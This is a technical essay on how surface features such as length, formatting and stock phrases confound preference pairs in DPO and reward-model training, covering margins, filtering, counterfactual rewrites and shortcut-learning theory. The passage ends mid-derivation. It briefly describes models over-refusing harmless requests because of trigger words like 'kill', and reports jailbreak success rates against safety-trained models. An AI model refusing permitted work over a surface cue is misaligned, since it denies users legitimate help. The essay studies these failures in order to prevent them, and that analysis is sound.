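# Surface features that vary more than the value being taught: filtering, reweighting and curricula in alignment training

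## Preference pairs, margins and confounds

In preference training, developers teach a language model how to answer by giving it preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or another model. Developers use these pairs to make models helpful and to teach them honesty, a sensible degree of doubt, and when to refuse a request. However, the two responses in a pair usually differ in more than one way.

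*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave confident, wrong answers. One answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and placed it at MIT in 2007, though Kalai finished in 2001. A developer could turn this question into a preference pair. The chosen response is "I don't know the title of his dissertation," and the rejected response gives the MIT title followed by three smooth paragraphs about what the thesis contains. The label is correct because the chosen response is more honest. But that response is also much shorter, sounds less sure, and contains the words "I don't know", and any of these differences would explain the label equally well. A model trained on thousands of such pairs might learn to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, or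 just to say it often, even for questions it could answer correctly.

Honesty is the intended property here, the one the developer means to teach. Length, tone and the stock phrase are confounds, features that the developer doesn't mean to teach but that differ between the responses and can predict the label. Which response a confound favours depends on the rest of the data. If annotators have mostly preferred long, assured answers, the dissertation pair is a counterexample pair, a correctly labelled pair in which the confound favours the rejected response. If all the pairs are like this one, hedging becomes the confound. A counterexample would then be a pair whose chosen response states plainly that Paris is the capital of France and whose rejected response hedges.

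### From labels to scores

To learn from comparisons, developers often train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. That requires some rule connecting scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a reward $r$, the probability that $y_1$ wins is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

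Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores each response wins half the time; a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, four points 98%. The reward model learns by minimising, over all the pairs, the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Developers then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

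Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the language model that would be optimal under the penalised objective and worked backwards to the reward it implies. That reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences, the extra term cancels. What is left, for the model in training, is the score

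$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

and the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen reference model (normally a copy of the starting point), and $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model is tied to the reference. The score $s(y)$ is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the response has become than it was under the reference. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, their scores differ by 0.46. Bradley-Terry converts that difference into a 61% chance that the chosen response is preferred.

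DPO also weights preference pairs. In the gradient of its loss, each pair counts in proportion to $\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})$, where $r$ is a response's implicit reward. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair gets a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair gets 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if the chosen response's is higher by 2.

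Nothing in either loss refers to honesty. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes this plain with a simplified model in which a response is a list of features, some of them core (the preference really depends on them) and some spurious. The difference in reward between two responses is then

$$\theta_c \cdot \Delta\phi_c + \theta_s \cdot \Delta\phi_s,$$

where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the differences in core and spurious features and each $\theta$ is the weight the model has learned for them. The loss depends only on the sum, so training can lower it through the spurious term wherever that term helps to predict the winner. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use the same simplification, under which DPO amounts to ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Real language models are not this simple, of course,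 but the arithmetic is a good guide to where a confound gets in.

### Two margins and their uses

The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. An external margin takes its scores from outside the model in training, usually from a reward model:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Ratings from a judge model, a language model that grades answers, serve the same purpose. An implicit margin uses the implicit rewards, and is simply the expression inside the bracket of the DPO loss:

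$$m_{\text{im}} = s(y_w) - s(y_l).$$

Implicit and external margins are often far apart, although a model that had perfectly optimised a given reward would have implicit margins equal to the external ones. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two on UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of about 61,000 rated pairs. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. In an example from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, so the wrong answer went into the dataset as "chosen". The language model's implicit margin for the same pair was −5.5, which means it ranked the two answers correctly.

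That case also shows a weakness of external margins. When the scorer supplies both the labels and the scores, no margin can be negative, and a badly mislabelled pair looks unusually clear.

Practitioners use margins to filter, reweight or order preference pairs. Filtering drops the pairs whose margin lies outside some range, most often those with small margins. Reweighting keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a factor that depends on the margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), for example, gives more weight to low-margin pairs and less to high-margin pairs. A curriculum changes the order of the pairs in training, usually from large margins to small. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a scheme in which a judge ranks four responses to each prompt, and training starts with pairs of the best and worst responses and ends with pairs of the best and second best.

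The main reason for dropping pairs with small margins is label noise. If a label reflects the true difference in quality plus some random error, the error is more likely to flip the label when the two responses are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins 45% of the time when the true gap is 0.2, and 5% of the time when it is 3. The other reason is that training on fewer pairs takes less computation. The savings can be large, since *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. Some methods target bad labels more directly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concentrates its corrections on the comparisons most likely to be mislabelled and leaves most of the others at full weight.

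The argument from noise is good if the margin measures how much better the chosen response is. That is a lot to assume for a property such as honesty, partly because it is not obvious what a scorer would have to measure.

### Honesty, calibrated uncertainty and appropriate refusal

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that states only what it believes, a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an "undeluded" system as one that believes only what is true. A system can therefore be honest but wrong, or know the truth and lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test on this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first give a model a reason to lie about a fact, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. They measure honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy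 by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. An annotator who has an answer key but can't see the model's beliefs will in practice reward truthfulness rather than honesty, so much of the data used to teach honesty may really be data about knowledge.

The dissertation pair is hard to classify under these definitions. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, so it seems to have had no settled belief. Ren and colleagues put such cases in a separate class and do not count them as lies. By the wording of *Truthful AI*, however, asserting something one does not believe is a failure of honesty, whether or not one believes the opposite. The label on the dissertation pair is about honesty only under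 this stricter reading.

Even the strict reading may be too weak. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest, and borrow an example from the linguistics literature. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On their account, honest speech has to be as informative as the exchange requires. So honesty, as a training target, has two parts: asserting only what one believes, and not using true statements or silence to mislead. An evasively vague answer can meet the first requirement and still mislead.

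Calibrated uncertainty concerns how sure a model says it is. Of the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 80% should be correct. Formally, if $C$ is the stated confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C.$$

The usual measure of failure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that gets 60% of its answers right can reduce this error to zero by saying "I'm 60% sure" every time, but its stated confidence then doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separately measures discrimination, meaning whether correct answers get higher confidence than incorrect ones.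 Developers want both calibration and discrimination, but a confound would teach the model to hedge uniformly.

Appropriate refusal means declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and a model can fail at either. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The confound here is in the prompt as much as in the responses. If the preferred response is a refusal whenever the prompt contains a trigger word such as "kill", the model can learn to refuse because of the word rather than the harm.

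### How a confound can be strong

Calling a confound "strong" can mean several things, one of which is that it varies a great deal. Suppose a scorer's margin is the sum of a part due to honesty and a part due to length. Honesty adds 1 in every pair. Length adds 3 in the half of the pairs where the chosen response is longer, and subtracts 3 in the other half. The margin is then either 4 or −2, and all of the variation comes from length. Length is a dominant confound here, meaning that its contribution to the score difference varies more from pair to pair than the intended property's does. But it doesn't help predict the label, because the longer response is chosen exactly half the time.

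A stock phrase can predict the label perfectly without adding any variation to the margin. This happens if every chosen response and no rejected one opens with "I'm not certain, but" and the scorer adds 0.1 for it each time, which raises every margin by the same amount. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature's predictivity as how reliably it indicates the training label.

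In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) paired one response per prompt from Gemma-2-9B with one from the weaker Mistral-7B, and labelled the same pairs in two ways. When they always marked Gemma's response as chosen, its stylistic habits, such as using emojis, consistently coincided with the chosen label and appeared in the output of models trained on the pairs. A small Llama model trained this way fell from 15.3% to 8.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger one. When a reward model assigned the labels instead, only about 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma, and the same Llama model rose to 21.6%. Style may not explain the whole difference, because the reward model's labels were probably also more accurate.

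Availability, the other term that Hermann and colleagues define, is how easily a model can extract a feature from its input. Length is highly available, unlike whether a dissertation with a given title exists, which some models may have no information about. In their synthetic data, they make a feature more available by repeating it or widening its range of values, and less available by passing it through layers of nonlinear transformation. Variation and availability are therefore not wholly independent. A feature can still be high in one and low in the other, because a confound's dominance depends on the scorer's output while availability depends on the input to the model in training, and the scorer and the model are often different networks. Hermann and colleagues criticize an earlier theory for combining predictivity and availability into a single notion of feature "strength".

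A margin is a single number, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between two responses comes from the value being taught and how much from a confound. In the example with length, a filter that kept only pairs with positive margins would keep only the pairs in which the longer response won. Length, which didn't predict the labels before filtering, would then predict all of them. If length had added or subtracted 0.5 instead of 3, the same filter would have kept every pair. When does selecting, weighting or ordering pairs by their margin make a model rely more on a confound, and when does it leave that reliance unchanged or reduce it?

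## Measuring how far a surface feature separates the two responses

For a particular dataset, a developer can calculate from the pairs how well a surface feature alone predicts the labels. The developer can also rewrite responses and score them again to measure how much the feature changes the scorer's output compared with the intended property.

### The accuracy of a single feature

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, imagine a classifier that sees one feature of each response and nothing else. If only one response in a pair has the feature, the classifier picks that response as the chosen one. If both have it or neither does, it guesses. Let $P_{10}$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and $P_{01}$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The classifier gets the $P_{10}$ pairs right,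 the $P_{01}$ pairs wrong and half of the rest right, so its accuracy is

$$P_{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - P_{10} - P_{01}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{10} - P_{01}).$$

Now let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have the feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Pairs in which both responses have it add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $P_{10} - P_{01} = p_c - p_r$. If the feature is commoner among rejected responses, the classifier can bet against it, hence the absolute value:

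$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 70% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones contain bold text, then bold text alone recovers 75% of the labels. A feature that appears in 95% of both chosen and rejected responses recovers 50%, which is no better than chance. The derivation above doesn't require the two responses to be generated independently, although Curci and colleagues assume that they are. Length is simpler to measure, since one can count how often the chosen response is longer.

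Accuracies for different features can't be added together, because the features overlap. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines votes from a French site where people compare two chatbots' answers. Formatting alone classified 63.5% of the votes correctly, and adding length raised this only to 63.7%, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

In some datasets, a surface feature barely separates the two responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that length alone can't distinguish them. But an average over a whole dataset can hide a confound. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems, where 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses use numbered lists, and half are casual chat, where the percentages are reversed. Overall, half of the chosen and half of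 the rejected responses use lists, so list use predicts which response was chosen with only 50% accuracy. Within each kind of prompt, the accuracy is 80%. The model in training reads the prompt, so it can still learn to use lists for maths and avoid them in chat, despite the overall balance.

Developers should therefore compute the accuracy separately for each kind of prompt, though not for very small groups. With 100 pairs and no ties, chance moves the accuracy by about five points either way, and choosing whichever direction gives the higher accuracy each time makes every feature look a little predictive.

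### Always preferring the larger model

The formula is most worrying for pairs that come from two fixed models, one of which always supplies the chosen response. This is a cheap and popular way to make preference data. The argument for it comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it could already write better ones itself. They generated responses with Qwen models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, always marked the larger model's response as chosen, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs with DPO. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the standard dataset for that model, which relies on much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge. The size-based labels agreed with GPT-4o's 80.5% of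 the time.

Another of their experiments shows why this is worrying. They trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per response. Afterward it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the labels it wrote 1.1, and when both responses had three headings it wrote 6.1. They meant to teach headings here, but DPO would have taught them just as well if the difference had been accidental.

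Geng and colleagues also proved, for logistic regression, that the student improves if the useful part of the difference between its two teachers outweighs a "spurious noise" term. That term is largest when the teachers' errors line up with the student's own, which is rare in high dimensions. The student still picks up the teachers' errors if training goes on too long.

Curci and colleagues argue that using a fixed pair of generators is worse than adding occasional errors, because any habit that distinguishes the two models is linked to the preference label in the same direction throughout the data. To test this, they took the prompts from a dataset made for the small OLMo 2 model, in which many models had written the responses and a judge had labeled them. They then regenerated every response with one pair of models at a time and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred.

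Length predicted many of the labels. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs when Qwen3-4B supplied the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, compared with 55% in the original data. For a pair of Gemma 2 models the figure was 87%. For two OLMo 2 pairs it was only 48% and 44%, so a classifier was trained to find differences other than length. Its inputs were 11 style features, such as bold text, bullet points and the "####" that marks a final answer, taken from responses to a set of school maths problems. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier's AUROC was 83% on one of the two datasets tested and 100% on the other.

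The models seemed to pick up these clues in training. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original data. Curci and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, arguing that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses is the same in both datasets. I doubt that it is, because they replaced every response, and the difference in quality between a 4-billion-parameter model's responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's may be larger than the difference in the original pairs.

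 The benchmark results are better evidence, because a model that had learned an easy but real difference in quality should have improved.

The original data raised the average score of all six models that Curci and colleagues trained. With the Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B pair, three of the six got worse and the other three improved less than they had with the original data. They also tried four more generator pairs on a subset of the models, and then two mixtures of generators. The average score changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

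| Trained model | Original data | Average of five single pairs | Seven generators mixed | Nine generators in tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The small OLMo 2 model, for which the prompts were chosen, gained 4.80 points from the original data and lost 0.14 on average from the single pairs.

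Other developers have had more success with the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model that improved when its developers used Qwen3-32B for chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for rejected ones. They noticed that the chosen responses were longer, so in their chat data they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They also mixed in pairs labelled by a GPT judge, and the mixture worked better than either source alone. However, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one failed to improve a stronger student. A difference in size therefore doesn't guarantee that the student learns the right thing.

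*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student learns to prefer correct solutions in maths. The study took solutions from a single model and made four preference datasets from the same 3,500 problems: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. The student's score on maths problems rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every dataset, including the one that trained it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. Correct over incorrect produced the largest gain.

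Lee and colleagues think the student learns from the quality of the reasoning. They had a judge model rate each solution on five qualities, and selected the pairs with the largest differences on each. Selecting by step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before, worked most consistently, and 5,000 selected pairs did about as well as the full 16,500. But the five qualities are hard to separate, because using a stronger model for the chosen solutions widened the gaps in all five. A judge's rating of coherence may also reflect tidy formatting or length, so part of what the student learned may be a surface feature.

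### Does it help to use more generators?

Mixing generators should help if the problem is that each generator has its own habits. These habits are easy to recognise. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) identified which of five AI systems had written a response about 98% of the time from 24 formatting statistics, and about 37% of the time from length alone.

With many generators, the gap $p_c - p_r$ in the formula becomes an average over pairs of generators. If the chosen response's generator uses bold text 50 percentage points more often than the rejected response's generator in half the pairs, and 30 points less often in the other half, the average gap is 10 points and the accuracy falls to 55%. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine generators sorted into three tiers by benchmark score, always preferring the response from the higher tier. In the table, three of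 the four models did better than with single pairs, but all four either stayed well short of the original data or, in Mistral's case, gained almost nothing.

Most of the nine models did not appear in the single pairs, so this comparison changes more than the number of generators. The mixture of seven is a cleaner test because it reuses the earlier models, and its gains are smaller for three of the four students. Both mixtures also leave much of the confound in place. Top-tier models always supply chosen responses and bottom-tier models always supply rejected ones, so any habit that goes with the tier still predicts the label. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that mixing can't remove a feature that stronger models generally share, such as writing longer answers.

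*More is Less* (2025), a study of safety training, further complicates the case for diversity. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained six models on safety data and then attacked them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to extract harmful answers. For Llama 3.1, 56% of attacks succeeded when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the Llama model wrote the rejected ones. The rate was 30% when a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of 11 models, and 16% when it picked both from the Llama model's own responses. This last method was the safest for all six models. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the Llama model's almost perfectly, but the chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more when the Llama model wrote both.

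The number of generators matters less than whether knowing the generator reveals the label. If one generator produces both responses, $p_c$ and $p_r$ differ only through the scorer's selection, which may still favor a surface feature.

### Changing only the surface feature

It is tempting to check a scorer by comparing its average score for long responses with its average for short ones. But long responses may also be more accurate or better written, and the comparison lumps all of this together. The counterfactual test instead takes a response, changes only the feature in question and scores it again. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature on a reward $r$ as

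$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y^{(1)}) - r(x, y^{(0)})\big],$$

where $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(0)}$ are versions of the same response with and without the feature.

In practice a language model does the rewriting, and it rarely changes only one thing. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One such review, beginning "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. They therefore have the review rewritten again to begin with "It" and compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos and score −5.6, so the measured effect is zero.

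The double rewrite works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score adds to that of the feature. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, a rewriter often adds new facts when it lengthens a response, but can't add them in the same way when it shortens one. The correction still matters a lot in practice. Reber and colleagues found that the naive comparison greatly overstates how much several leading reward models favour length.

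*DynaCF* (2026) applies the idea to margins. It keeps the rejected response fixed, neutralises surface features such as formatting and tone in the chosen one, and records how far the margin moves and whether it becomes negative. The same procedure works on the rejected response. It also works on the intended property, so the effects of that property and the surface features can be compared on one scale.

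Suppose that, for the earlier question about Adam Kalai's dissertation, a reward model scores "I don't know the title" at 1.2 and the three false paragraphs about MIT at 2.0. The margin, the first score minus the second, is −0.8. If cutting the false answer to one sentence lowers its score to 0.5, the margin becomes 0.7, so length contributed −1.5 to the original margin. If the three paragraphs are instead rewritten at the same length to say that the title is unknown, and that version scores 2.9, the margin is −1.7, so honesty contributed 0.9. If the contributions are additive, the remaining −0.2 comes from other differences, such as tone.

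To tell whether length is a dominant confound, the developer needs a sample of pairs rather than a single one. The developer calculates how much length and honesty each contribute to the margin in every pair, then compares the standard deviations of the two contributions across the sample. Single-feature accuracy can't replace this comparison, because a confound such as the stock phrase "I'm not certain, but" can predict every label without adding any variation to the margin.

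Human votes allow a rougher comparison without any rewriting. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fits a statistical model to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous responses. Other things being equal, a user with average tastes prefers a perfectly accurate answer 57% of the time over one that a judge model scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy, and prefers a response that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time.

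That understates accuracy relative to length, because larger errors lower an answer's chance of winning much more. An answer scored 7 for accuracy beats one scored 3 in 73% of comparisons. Across all responses, accuracy contributes an estimated standard deviation of roughly 0.8 in the log-odds units of the Bradley-Terry model, and length about 0.4. Length therefore influences these votes but does not dominate them, at least for the average user. The estimates hold other measured features constant but do not come from an experiment, and the spread between two answers to the same prompt could differ.

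### Unnamed features and markers that belong to the task

Both measurements require the developer to name the feature beforehand. Wang and colleagues suspected that length, formatting and relevance were the surface features a model had learned from a dataset. After training on the original data, 51% of attacks on the model succeeded. The rate was 49% when they equalised average length, 60% when they removed formatting artefacts and 53% when they matched relevance, so the model had probably learned something else. A classifier that reads the whole text can detect a difference between the responses without being given a feature, but that difference may be the intended property. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a language model proposes features that might explain a score. The test is then to add each feature to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring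 one, and see whether the scores move as expected.

It can also be unclear whether a feature is a confound. The "####" in the maths data may be part of the answer format that the prompt requests. Curci and colleagues reply that if the task required the marker, both responses would contain it and it wouldn't predict the label. This holds only if both generators follow instructions equally well. If the larger model includes the marker more often, the marker predicts the label because the larger model is doing the task better.

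Honesty and refusal raise the same difficulty. In a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a refusal phrase might appear in every chosen response to a harmful prompt and in every rejected response to a harmless one. The phrase then predicts which response was chosen with 50% accuracy overall and 100% accuracy within each kind of prompt. The developer wants this pattern, so long as the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart by harm and not by a trigger word. Likewise, "I don't know the title" would no longer be an honest answer if a rewrite removed the admission of ignorance. A developer can vary the wording to test whether the scorer favours a stock phrase, but the admission itself is part of the property being taught.

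## Which feature a model learns when several predict the label

Suppose length alone predicts 65% of the labels in a dataset and honesty alone predicts 60%. A model trained on it might rely on either or both, and it won't necessarily favour the better predictor. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and synthetic data, where researchers can control how well each feature predicts the label and check which one a network uses.

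### Reliable features and easy ones

Hermann and colleagues built each example in their synthetic data from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut". Both tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut did so no more often than that. Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6. To produce the network's input, the researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor and a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then added the two vectors. A larger factor for the shortcut made it more available without making it a better predictor.

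They then tested each trained network on 900 inputs that covered a grid of core and shortcut values, including many in which the two disagreed. The reliance score is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut can be correct, because two imperfect features often predict the label better than one. So they defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance score minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

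With these settings, the optimal classifier gives a shortcut that is right 85% of the time about 40% of the weight it gives the core feature. It gives no weight to a shortcut that is right 78% of the time, because the core feature already contains all the information that shortcut has about the class.

Neural networks gave the shortcut more weight than this. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was the worse predictor. One network reached a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

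Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks. A network with ReLU units (a common nonlinear type) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of its class averages from zero. Here $\mu$ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that feature's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. Because the derivation uses several approximations, the rule is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

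The same thing happened with photographs. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a standard image network made far more mistakes than an optimal classifier would on waterbirds shown on land and landbirds shown on water. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced these mistakes.

How easily a language model can extract a feature depends on its pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. In one task, the model earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. The word "review" appeared alongside the high ratings, so the model could use it as a shortcut. The researchers measured how quickly a classifier could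 learn to detect each feature from GPT-2's internal representations. The easier the intended feature was to detect relative to the shortcut, the better the model did when only one of the two was present.

Cruz and colleagues then added training prompts that contained the shortcut without the intended feature. In three tasks with progressively harder intended features, these prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model stopped following the shortcut. In the hardest task, with many of these prompts, the model apparently learned to write negative text whatever the prompt said, instead of learning the intended feature. Counterexample pairs could fail similarly if the model can't extract the property they are meant to teach.

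### Speed of learning and the neural tangent kernel

When a network takes a training step on one example, its outputs for other examples change too. The neural tangent kernel measures by how much. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ and a network output $f$, it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\omega f(x) \cdot \nabla_\omega f(x'),$$

where $\nabla_\omega$ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. In very wide networks the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes the course of learning possible to calculate.

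An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that the network learns independently of the other patterns, at a speed set by its eigenvalue $\lambda$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error in that pattern after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. If the eigenvalue of the shortcut's pattern is five times that of the core feature's pattern, 40% of the core feature's error remains when the shortcut's error has fallen to 1% of its starting value.

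Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are typically the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They prove this for linear networks trained on clustered data. Most examples are in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few are in clusters where it doesn't. A pattern's eigenvalue rises with its cluster's share of the data, so the network learns the majority pattern first.

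Slower patterns could still catch up, but Lim and colleagues show that variance within the clusters prevents them from catching up completely. If the cluster averages are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the final weight for a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data has size

$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of examples around their cluster's average. Take two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.001, their weights are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.990. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.50. With almost no scatter the network can fit both clusters, but with more it has to compromise, and the larger cluster counts for more. This variance is the scatter of examples within a group. It is different from the variation that a dominant confound adds to the margin.

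Other researchers had blamed shortcut learning on classifiers continually increasing the margin by which they classify each example correctly, and proposed a penalty on large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that even a very strong penalty leaves the network with the same relative weights as squared-error training, which still favours the shortcut.

They also examined a pretrained image network on Waterbirds and on a set of celebrity faces. The shortcut labels matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions more closely than the true labels did. This evidence is weaker because they chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions. They point out that an eigenvalue doesn't always predict a feature's final influence well.

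### How DPO gives weight to a confound

These results are about classifying one input at a time, whereas DPO compares two responses. Moya and colleagues analyse DPO by splitting the feature difference between the responses, $\Delta\phi$, into a causal part $\Delta\phi_c$ (the intended property) and a spurious part $\Delta\phi_s$ (the confound). They assume a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The implicit margin is then $\beta\,\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model.

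Every pair counts equally at the start, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average difference, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$. If chosen responses are longer on average, length gains weight on that step, even if honesty would explain the same choices just as well.

As training continues, pairs that the model already ranks correctly count for less. While the implicit margins are small, this decline is roughly linear, and the weights settle where

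$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

The second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ contains the average squared difference in each feature and the average product of the differences in any two features. The equation gives the weights that bring the implicit margins of all the pairs as close as possible to 2, in the least-squares sense.

With one causal and one spurious feature, the confound's weight is

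$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

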